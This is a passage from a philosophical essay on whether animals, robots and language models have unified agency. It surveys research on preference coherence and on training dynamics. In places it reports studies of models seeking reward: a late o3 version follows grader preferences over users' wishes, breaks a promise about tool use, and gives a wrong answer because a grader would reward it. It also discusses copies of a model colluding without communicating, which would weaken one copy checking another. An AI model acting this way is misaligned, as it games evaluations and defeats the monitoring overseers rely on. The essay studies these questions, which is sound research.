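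A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. One of its behaviours drove it towards anything shaped like a table, where it was more likely to detect a can. When Herbert detected a can, it turned to face it. The arm started to reach once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. These behaviours hardly communicated with each other, because each responded to what the robot's sensors picked up at the time. If somebody put a can into its hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, just as if Herbert had found the can itself.

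The can-collecting robot Herbert seems to have minimal agency, since it kept searching until it found a can and steered around the furniture on the way. Anyone who assumed that it wanted cans could have predicted much of what it did. But a realist would find no plan for collecting cans inside it, and Brooks thought that only an observer would attribute central control to such a robot. Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness, which is a matter of behaviour, from goal-directedness, which requires real inner representations of goals. Herbert had only outcome-directedness. It had nothing like a second-order desire, but Frankfurt's wantons also lack second-order desires and still act. It also chose without following any principle, yet it was hardly Korsgaard's heap of impulses, because its behaviours regularly combined to get a can off a desk.

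### Eight semi-independent arms

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended almost as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The brain apparently doesn't have to work out every detail of a reach, because circuits in the arm can do much of it.

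An octopus's eight sucker-covered arms could easily get stuck to one another. Nir Nesher and colleagues reported in 2014 that a severed arm stays active for about an hour, and that its suckers grip most things but not octopus skin. Something in the skin, probably a chemical, stops the suckers from attaching. This keeps the arms from interfering with each other without the brain having to track where they all are. A similar reflex would have saved the animal's nuts and moss.

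The octopus's brain can also take control of its arms. Live octopuses in Nesher's study sometimes gripped severed arms, so the animal as a whole can override what its suckers would otherwise do. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a transparent maze to food they could see. The route left the water, so the arm could not find the food by its chemical traces.

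An octopus's arms control many details of their own movement, but they work together when it hunts or escapes, so the octopus is a poor example of a creature whose parts act without coordination. It is harder to say whether each arm is also an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which treats agency as rational behaviour directed at goals, shows that the number of agents in a group can depend on the standard of rationality used. Some groups don't count as a single agent under the standard that each member makes the best response to what the others do, but do under other standards. Withdrawing from a pinch protects an arm, but the arm can't feed itself or stay alive for long on its own, so it has a much weaker claim to agency than Barandiaran's bacteria.

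### Coordination by the surroundings or by design

Herbert's behaviours worked together partly because people in its offices left their cans on tables, so driving towards a table was a good way to find a can. If people had left their cans on the floor, the same behaviours might have taken Herbert from one empty table to another all day. Similarly, the animal in the tree would have had no trouble if its tree had contained two hollows, one for nuts and one for moss. Its drives would still have competed, but neither would have undone what the other did.

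An observer who takes the intentional stance may find the animal with two hollows as coherent as one that weighs nuts against moss. Shea's account can distinguish them, because he looks for mechanisms as well as coherent behaviour. In a tree with only one hollow, the animal that weighs its drives would still manage, while the other would begin to empty its nest.

This test assumes we know where the animal ends and its surroundings begin. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on assumptions like this one, which the system itself doesn't settle. If we counted the two hollows as part of the animal, as we might count a snail's shell as part of the snail, the animal's coordination would be internal. But some boundaries are better than others, and the hollows have a weaker claim to be included than the shell because a snail takes its shell along when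 it moves, while the animal has to leave the tree behind.

Coordination by design passes the same test. Herbert's builders decided which behaviours would override which, but the robot then carried those priorities in its own circuits. Natural selection presumably did the same for the octopus's skin. A mechanism's origin may affect whether a person is responsible for what she does, as in Watson's example of the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World*, but it doesn't affect whether the mechanism coordinates anything.

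This kind of coordination is enough for minimal agency, but it isn't a unified will, because a priority in a circuit settles conflicts without anyone deciding them from a standpoint. People can also use their surroundings to carry out decisions they have already made. The smoker throws out her ashtrays on Sunday and stays out of the yard at eleven on Monday, so for much of the week she isn't tempted. Her behaviour may then look just like a woman's who lives where nobody sells cigarettes. But the smoker arranged her surroundings because she had decided to quit, and if a colleague at the next desk took up smoking, she could ask to move.

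## How unified the goals of language models are

Nearly everything a language model does comes from training. Nobody writes priorities into it the way Herbert's builders wrote them into that robot. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) slightly after each guess. They then have it answer questions and carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This second kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

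Training on text and training with rewards could each leave a model with several motives. The text comes from millions of people who wanted different things, and a model that predicts it well must be able to continue both a sermon and a sales pitch convincingly. Different motives can also earn the same reward, so rewards don't select a single one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

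Philosophers disagree about whether language models have desires at all. Here a model's preference is just its tendency to choose one option over another.

### Fitting values to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether these preferences are consistent with one another. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

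They then looked for values that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its value varies from one occasion to the next, and

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. If both variances are 1, a model will choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time when its average value is 2 higher than *y*'s, but only about 53 per cent of the time when it is 0.1 higher. If a model's choices follow no stable order, they will fit badly whatever values the researchers try.

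The values fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive, and fewer of their preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the chance of a circle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if each pair were settled by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results.

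The models' preference order was less reliable outside the A-or-B format. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value a little more than 60 per cent of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the fitted values don't explain many of the answers.

A model's choices can also fit a single scale of value that its statements contradict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

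GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Discounting of this kind makes Ainslie's smoker change her mind as the cigarette gets closer. Larger models may therefore rank outcomes more consistently without being more unified over time, although these models only answered questions about delays and did not have to wait.

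### Ladders of value

*Incoherent Values?* (2026), by a research group called the MINT Lab, found much less coherence. The lab turned each of 100 options from the earlier study into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. The ladder for ten minutes of human happiness, for example, runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. When both options came from the same ladder, the models ranked them correctly 97.3 per cent of the time.

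The researchers then compared every step of a ladder with one fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. A model should choose a better version over the alternative at least as often as a worse one. With the alligator as the alternative, a version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 broke this rule twice, choosing human happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. On average, models followed the rule in only 59.5 per cent of cases.

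Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested, since GPT-5.4's best score was 58.6 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini's was 74.3 per cent. Models generally did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Neither study included models as capable as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, so current models could be more coherent than those tested.

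The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A model can break the MINT Lab's rule without having circular preferences. Suppose it chose happiness over the alligator 80 per cent of the time at one step and 70 per cent at the next. It would still prefer happiness both times. Its preferences would be circular only if the rate fell from above 50 per cent to below it. So the score of 59.5 per cent doesn't mean that the other 40.5 per cent of cases contained circles.

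The ladder is also a stricter test, because a single decrease counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up independently had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, a model would pass only about 60 per cent of the time. Some decreases may also be due to chance. Each rate in the alligator example comes from 20 trials. If a model's real tendency rose from 50 to 60 per cent between one rung and the next, 20 trials at each would still show a decrease about one time in five.

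The studies also compare different things. Two outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, so a model almost always chooses between them consistently. Neighbouring steps on a ladder may differ only slightly, so its choices between them may be less consistent. Similarly, a shopper can be sure that she prefers a house to a bicycle but contradict herself about which of forty jams she likes best.

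Even so, the models can evidently tell the steps apart, because they nearly always order them correctly when shown both at once. Most of the incoherence that the MINT Lab found is therefore between separate decisions rather than within a single one.

### Must a word predictor choose in circles?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that progress can't make language models' choices fully consistent. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then produces either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. An agent picks the action with the highest expected value, whereas a language model picks the description of an action that is likely to come next. Goldstein thinks that only choosing by expected value can produce full consistency.

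The problem is easiest to see with statements. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked whether B is true, and 0.8 when asked whether A or B is true. These probabilities are reasonable if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always gives the most likely answer, it will answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the third, which is a contradiction.

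Something similar can happen with preferences. Imagine that a model's training text leaves it equally uncertain between three rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
| Second ranking | Coffee | Juice | Tea |
| Third ranking | Juice | Tea | Coffee |

Two of the three rankings put tea above coffee, two put coffee above juice, and two put juice above tea. If the model always gives the most likely answer, its preferences will be circular, like those of the man who kept paying 10p to change his drink. Combining the rankings gives an inconsistent result even though each ranking is consistent, as happened when the three members of the department voted on a logic course.

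If the model instead draws each answer at random, its answers can form a circle whenever the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. With these three rankings, a third of its sets of answers would be circular. But if it were 99 per cent likely to choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice, only about one set in a hundred would be circular. An architecture can therefore guarantee some incoherence, but the amount may be small.

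Goldstein considers reinforcement learning irrelevant to the argument, because a model still turns probabilities into words afterwards. That is true, but reinforcement learning changes the role of those probabilities. Before it, a probability of 0.7 for "tea" is a prediction about how a text continues. Afterwards, the probability is more like the strength of a habit that training has adjusted according to the results the habit produced. Developers could in principle reward a single ranking until the model almost never departed from it.

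This weakens the argument's assumption that an ideally rational model would be uncertain about claims of preference. The assumption suits a system that predicts what other people will write, since they disagree, much better than it suits a system with habits of its own. The remaining point is that anything that chooses partly at random will sometimes contradict itself. This applies to people too, and psychologists originally developed the bell-curve formula to describe human judgements.

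The MINT Lab's results also suggest that later training makes a large practical difference. The version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text kept to the rule about ladders in 10.1 per cent of cases. The further-trained version scored 70.7 per cent in one test and 79.5 per cent in another.

Goldstein allows that the argument may not apply to a model within a single conversation, because its earlier choices are part of the text it continues, and it could notice that a third exchange would bring it back to juice. On this view, each conversation might contain an agent that lasts only until the conversation ends, even if the underlying model isn't an agent. Goldstein also suggests that models may be too incoherent to have beliefs and desires. That seems doubtful for a model whose preferences are circular in only one set out of a hundred, because anyone who knew its usual ranking could predict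 nearly all its choices.

### From one conversation to the next

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that programs built on language models lack the stability of normal agents. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings and stay recognisably the same over time. But a language model keeps no record of a conversation unless the next prompt includes it. It may answer the same question differently the second time, and a small change of wording can reverse its answer. It also deals with the world through text, so a misleading description can change the situation it responds to.

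A record of earlier exchanges helps, but the model's continuity then depends on whoever keeps the record. If a summary leaves out a commitment, the model can't take that commitment into account.

Perrier and Bennett give arguments rather than measurements, and their points threaten different kinds of unity. The lack of memory mainly threatens unity over time. If a model agrees on Monday to keep a report under ten pages and has no record of this on Tuesday, the agreement can't settle what it does next, the way one of Bratman's plans would. But the model may have the same preferences on both days because its weights haven't changed, just as a person with amnesia may still dislike the same foods.

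Sensitivity to wording is more serious because it can give a model different preferences in two prompts that mean the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues averaged out some of this effect by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and pooling the answers. With this method, a model that always answered "A" would have been scored as indifferent between all 500 outcomes rather than as inconsistent.

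### Whether training unifies motives

The MINT Lab takes the GLM-4.5 scores as strong evidence that a model trained only on text contains many possible characters, and that later training selects among them. If so, later training unifies a model to some extent. But *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that reinforcement learning can then change the selected character in ways that are hard to predict, and that it leaves the character's motives largely undetermined.

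Training can spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. If accurate answers in training also tend to be apologetic, rewarding accuracy will make the model more apologetic. In a simple simulation, the researchers varied how strongly a trait correlated with rewarded behaviour, and the equation closely matched the trait's level. A trait absent at the start couldn't spread, however useful it would have been. A model could collect many unrelated traits through such correlations.

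Varied training may have the opposite effect. A trick for passing programming tests is useless for writing a letter, but working out what the grader wants may earn a reward in both tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking (acting on beliefs about what earns a reward) more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists reward-seeking among several motives that training could favour for similar reasons, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. These hypotheses may become easier to test because Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

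Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain programming style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure was

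grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it.

If the first copy used the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. It stayed small when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved.

In another test, the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether its documents implied that graders reward honesty affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. A model whose only goal was graders' approval would keep such promises in some settings and break them in others, so it would appear inconsistent in tests of honesty despite having a single goal.

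This also makes it hard to tell whether a model's failures are random or systematic. When asked for a random odd number, a late version of a model in the study answered 4. Its written reasoning referred to a stray piece of text indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, but the answer alone looks like a random slip. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and tests.

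Reward-seeking doesn't seem to be inevitable. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it gives some reason not to generalise from o3.

Developers can't simply infer what a model will be like from their training methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, roughly how far they do what their developers intend. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that mixing several training objectives can produce generalists, but also "conditional policies", where a model behaves differently under different conditions.

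When training produces a consistent character, it may be one that nobody chose. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point and let it score its own answers. The resulting models were largely consistent with themselves but very different from each other. Some claimed to have feelings, one took on the persona of a loyal party member, and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

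Apart from the o3 study, most of the case for a single dominant motive rests on theory and toy models. The evidence so far fits at least as well with a mixture of a few tendencies that operate almost everywhere and many habits that appear only in situations like those where the model learned them.

### Consistent choices and a standpoint

If a model kept to the MINT Lab's rule on every ladder, it would trade off its goals in a stable way, as Shea's condition requires, at least in its answers to questions. But it wouldn't follow that the model chose from a standpoint of its own, because a shop's price list also ranks every item without circularity and has no standpoint.

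Mazeika and colleagues fitted values to models' answers and could then predict those values from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the order isn't just something an observer imposes on the answers. But a system can contain information that it doesn't use. The evidence would be stronger if changing the internal activity that carries a value changed the model's choices to match.

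The same researchers added outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later flip, which came close to testing for second-order desires. Larger models were more averse to flips in their strongest preferences. Frankfurt holds that someone who cares about a thing also wants to keep wanting it, and these answers fit that description. But people often write that they would hate to lose their values, so a model could have learned to give such answers from its training text alone. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave up something else it preferred in order to keep a preference.

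Inconsistent answers don't prove that a will is divided, either. The woman who couldn't rank a job abroad against staying near her ill father might give different answers if she had to choose "A" or "B" twenty times. She would look incoherent if the test varied the job's salary, because it gives her no way to say that she can't rank the two options. She could still decide once, book her flight and keep to her decision.

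## What the accounts imply for artificial agents

Tests of a model's preferences pool answers from many separate exchanges, as if a single entity had given them all. A story in Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), *How to Count AIs*, gives reason to question this assumption. In 2030 a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small, cheap models to examine the router. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and the others report that they followed their instructions. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains.

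### Five candidates

A model's weights are the most lasting candidate for the agent, since every copy of the model uses the same ones. But they are stored numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. Sharing weights also doesn't seem enough to make the copies one agent, since identical twins have the same genes and are still counted as two.

A running copy of a model at least does something. It works through a single conversation or task, and what it has already written affects what it writes next. But it may last only a few minutes, and even in that time its computation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

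Another candidate is the character a model presents, such as the polite assistant that Anthropic calls Claude. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems, points out that the same weights could support a helpful character or a sneaky one, and that developers could probably recreate a character by training a different model on enough examples of it. The essay is named after an aspen grove in Utah, where about 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from one root system. Each tree can be felled separately, so whether you count one organism or thousands depends on what you want to know.

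Developers can also build a program around a model that lets it save notes, search the web and run code. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain his agency. Finally, several copies of a model can work as a team, like the seventeen in the homeowner's house.

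### Acting without one body

Korsgaard's argument from having one body doesn't apply to a team of copies of the same model. A person who wants to be in both Paris and Rome tonight has to choose, but two copies can book both flights at once. They have to agree only when they need something that only one of them can use at a time, such as a file they are both editing or an account with enough money for one ticket. Korsgaard could accept this, because the body was never essential to her argument.

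Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement that could replace the body. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so a contract made without one would not be the company's, just as a pundit's demands are not Canada's. The company would hold the money and computing power that its managers need for their goals, so the managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to pursue coherent goals.

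This gives the managers a reason for unity only if they already have long-term goals, as Korsgaard's medical student does. A copy that aims only to finish today's task has little reason to protect next year's budget. Competition between companies could still favour the coherent ones, but slowly, and a badly run company could do a lot of harm before its money ran out.

A shared task and a shared record may do more to unify copies of a system into one agent. Suppose one copy drafts a plan for a new clinic, another works out the budget, and the two must produce one report. If the second finds no money for the building, they have to reconcile their conclusions, and shared notes let them do so. This case resembles Rovane's department, although the notes help only if the copies treat them as reasons and not just as more text.

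Training can also coordinate copies that share no record. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two copies that work on different parts of a mathematics problem and are rewarded only if they solve it together. Developers could train two companies' models together this way. Each model might learn habits that suit the other's, as tennis partners do, without the pair having a single standpoint.

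*The Artificial Self* argues that AI systems' models of themselves influence their behaviour. *Literature Review*, which summarises the paper, reports that changing where a model draws the boundary of its identity can affect its tendency to do harm as much as changing its goals does. An artificial agent's beliefs about its boundaries may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, like the smoker's belief that she has quit. But a copy would not learn what the other copies were doing just by believing that it was all of them.

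### Where each account would look for an agent

| Account | What it requires | Most promising candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Desires about which desires to act on | A character, in a running copy |
| Korsgaard | Choice on principle by something that must act as one | A program or team with shared resources |
| Bratman | Lasting plans and policies that guide decisions | A program with memory |
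| Rovane | A commitment to reason from one set of thoughts | A running copy, or a team with a common task |
| Shea | A mechanism for trading off goals in a stable way | A running copy or a program |

Frankfurt's requirement is the hardest to test. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, knew of no evaluation of whether AI systems can reflect on their own goals and change themselves as a result. Mazeika and colleagues' questions about changes of preference came close to such an evaluation but didn't settle whether systems can do this. A system without second-order volitions would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, which is still an agent.

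On Bratman's account, a program's note can work much like a policy. Suppose a shopping program has a note never to use a customer's card without asking. The note works this way if the program consults it before every purchase and rejects plans that conflict with it. The shop's owner may have written the note, but people also copy many of their policies from others. A more serious difficulty is that the program's other instructions may conflict with the note. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI system's goals to its training text, two kinds of reinforcement learning, the developer's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, and these often conflict. By Bratman's condition, the note wouldn't represent where the program stands if the program also had a policy of completing every sale.

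On Shea's account, it matters whether we test a single copy of a model for agency or a team of copies. Two copies with the same weights might each make stable trade-offs, but if one is told to cut a clinic's costs and the other to shorten its waiting times, the first may cancel shifts the second has just added. Each copy would then be coherent, but the team would undo its own work, like the animal that kept throwing out its nuts and moss.

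### Other reasons for denying agency

Some philosophers' reasons for denying that language models are agents have little to do with conflicting motives. Under Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions, an agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, generate the norms it follows through its own activity, and be the source of its dealings with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, since it builds its own membrane, needs the sugar to survive, and moves itself. ChatGPT, by contrast, depends on people to maintain it, gets its goals from outside, and waits for a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that memory and tools can help a model partly meet the third condition, but not the other two.

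Of the three conditions, only the first concerns unity, and it requires the unity of an organism, so a model with perfectly consistent preferences would still fail it. Brooks's robot Herbert would fail too, although Herbert seemed to have minimal agency, so the three conditions describe something more demanding than minimal agency.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that models can't bear moral responsibility because they can't commit themselves to anything. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks a model's words likewise have meaning only because people interpret them. Keshet also argues that models don't take their outputs as their own. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, but Keshet considers this a random draw rather than a choice.

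Keshet is right about random draws, but they don't rule out choice, since a person's decision might also depend partly on chance events in her brain. The argument also relies on a description of training in which models learn only the statistical patterns of language and never train on their own outputs. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which may reward a model for correct proofs or working programs. A model trained this way might still not understand what it writes, but Keshet needs more than the description of training to show that the model doesn't respond to reasons.

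Part of Keshet's argument does concern unity. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, with no single perspective from which to reconcile the two. This is a good objection to treating all the conversations as one agent. It is a weaker objection to treating a single running copy as one, because, as Barandiaran and Almendros note, models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked.

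Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent by how far it has each of seven capacities, rather than by a single test: representing its situation, pursuing goals, estimating the value of its options, making decisions, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva, for example, doesn't simply have more or less agency than a program that writes software. The larva can swim towards light and find somewhere to settle but can't plan, while the program can plan well but people still set most of its goals.

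This is a graded view of agency but not the graded form of the unity thesis, because unity isn't one of the seven capacities. Chai and Railton say that AI systems lack a unified self but can still be agents, as corporations are. Ward's view is closer to the unity thesis, since he ties a system's degree of agency to how robustly it adapts to pursue coherent goals. A versatile but erratic program would rank differently under the two views. Chai and Railton's seems better for describing what such a program can do, while Ward's gives more weight to whether its abilities serve any lasting purpose.

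### Coalitions, hierarchies and separate parts

If artificial agents have parts with different goals, explaining their agency may require a theory that doesn't start from a single will. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that reach decisions by a procedure that gives them no reason to misrepresent what they want. But honest members can still reach inconsistent decisions together. The three members of the department that voted on a logic course were all honest, and majority voting still produced a contradiction.

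In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents within agents, such as departments within a company. The theory would describe the whole and the parts with the same kind of mathematical object and cover conflicts between levels, as when a company gains power at its employees' expense. Kulveit suggests that training might leave a model with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. He contrasts people who suppress many of their motives, in a sort of "internal dictatorship", with people whose motives cooperate. Plato's oligarchic man would belong to the first group.

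A review of Kulveit's proposal uses a simple model to show that agents don't always form a larger agent. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. The review counts a choice as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Tossing a coin can be best for a player who expects the other to anticipate any definite choice. But if both toss coins, the four possible results are equally likely, so whatever goal the pair might have, the value of tossing is the average of the four. Choosing the best result directly would be at least as good, so the two players can each act intentionally while the pair does not.

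Kulveit treats something as an agent when doing so helps predict it. Nobody has yet shown that we can predict more by treating a model's tendency to be helpful as a little agent than by treating it as a tendency. Until someone does, there is no need to suppose that a model with conflicting tendencies contains several agents.

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* explores a different possibility, in which no component needs to be an agent. It distinguishes an agent's goals, planning ability, awareness of its situation and means of carrying out plans, and suggests that separate systems could supply them. Google Maps, for example, plans routes but has no desires. The arrangement resembles Korsgaard's constitution, because each part has a different job in producing an action. But if a person supplies the goals and approves the plans, she may be the only agent, and the other parts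 may be her tools. The danger is that a system trained to plan well might acquire its own goals and slant its plans towards them.

### Whether a divided system is safer

A system that can't stick to an aim is less likely to carry out a long harmful plan. If the plan takes a hundred steps and the system has a 95 per cent chance of continuing at each, it will finish only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But such a system would be just as bad at keeping a commitment. If it had a 95 per cent chance of resisting each temptation to break a promise, it would be equally unlikely to resist a hundred in a row.

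Division therefore gives some protection against long plans but very little against harm that takes a single step, such as deleting a company's records. A team of copies may also be more reliable than any one copy. If three copies voted on each step of the plan and their lapses were independent, the chance of finishing it would rise to about 48 per cent. Copies of one model probably tend to lapse in the same places, so the real improvement would be smaller.

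*The Pando Problem* warns that copies of a model might also cooperate without communicating, because each can expect the others to do whatever it does. The essay suggests making your hands fence with toothpicks. They can't easily have a real fight, because the same brain controls both and knows what each is about to do. Copies don't share thoughts like this, but developers who use one copy to check another should still not assume that the two are independent.

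Arbel and colleagues give the best argument for unity. The law can deter something only if it has fairly stable goals and lasts long enough to lose something by breaking the rules. A unified system is therefore easier to govern, though it might still do harm if it decided that a crime was worth the fine. Division is unlikely to last as a safeguard, because companies want systems that can finish long tasks, and the steadiness this requires would also let a system complete long harmful tasks.

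### Responsibility and moral standing

Keshet holds that responsibility for what models do stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Arbel and colleagues also want to hold them liable, but say the law can't rely on this alone when an AI system does something its owner couldn't reasonably have foreseen. They compare this to punishing only the employer when a shop employee commits murder, which would be absurd. The two positions are compatible, because a fine can change a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't deserve blame. Chai and Railton make a similar point about corporations, which courts can fine or break up without supposing that they have a unified psyche. But a sanction needs a target that persists, so it would be poorly suited to a copy of a model that stopped running months ago.

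Moral standing, which something has if its interests count for their own sake, depends less on unity. A newborn has hardly any unity of will, yet it matters morally because it can suffer. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen explores a different basis for standing by imagining Artemis, who may be a human, an alien or a robot. Artemis reflects on her desires, identifies with some and rejects others. If this kind of autonomy gives something moral standing, Frankfurt's account bears directly on how people should treat AI systems. Ward argues that trying to control an AI system might be wrong if the system were a person.

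Even then, someone would have to decide how many such beings there were. Ward asks whether every copy of a model's weights would be a separate person, and what would follow if one copy changed slightly. Closing a conversation might end a life if each running copy were a person, but perhaps not if the character were the person, because the same character would still be talking to thousands of other people.
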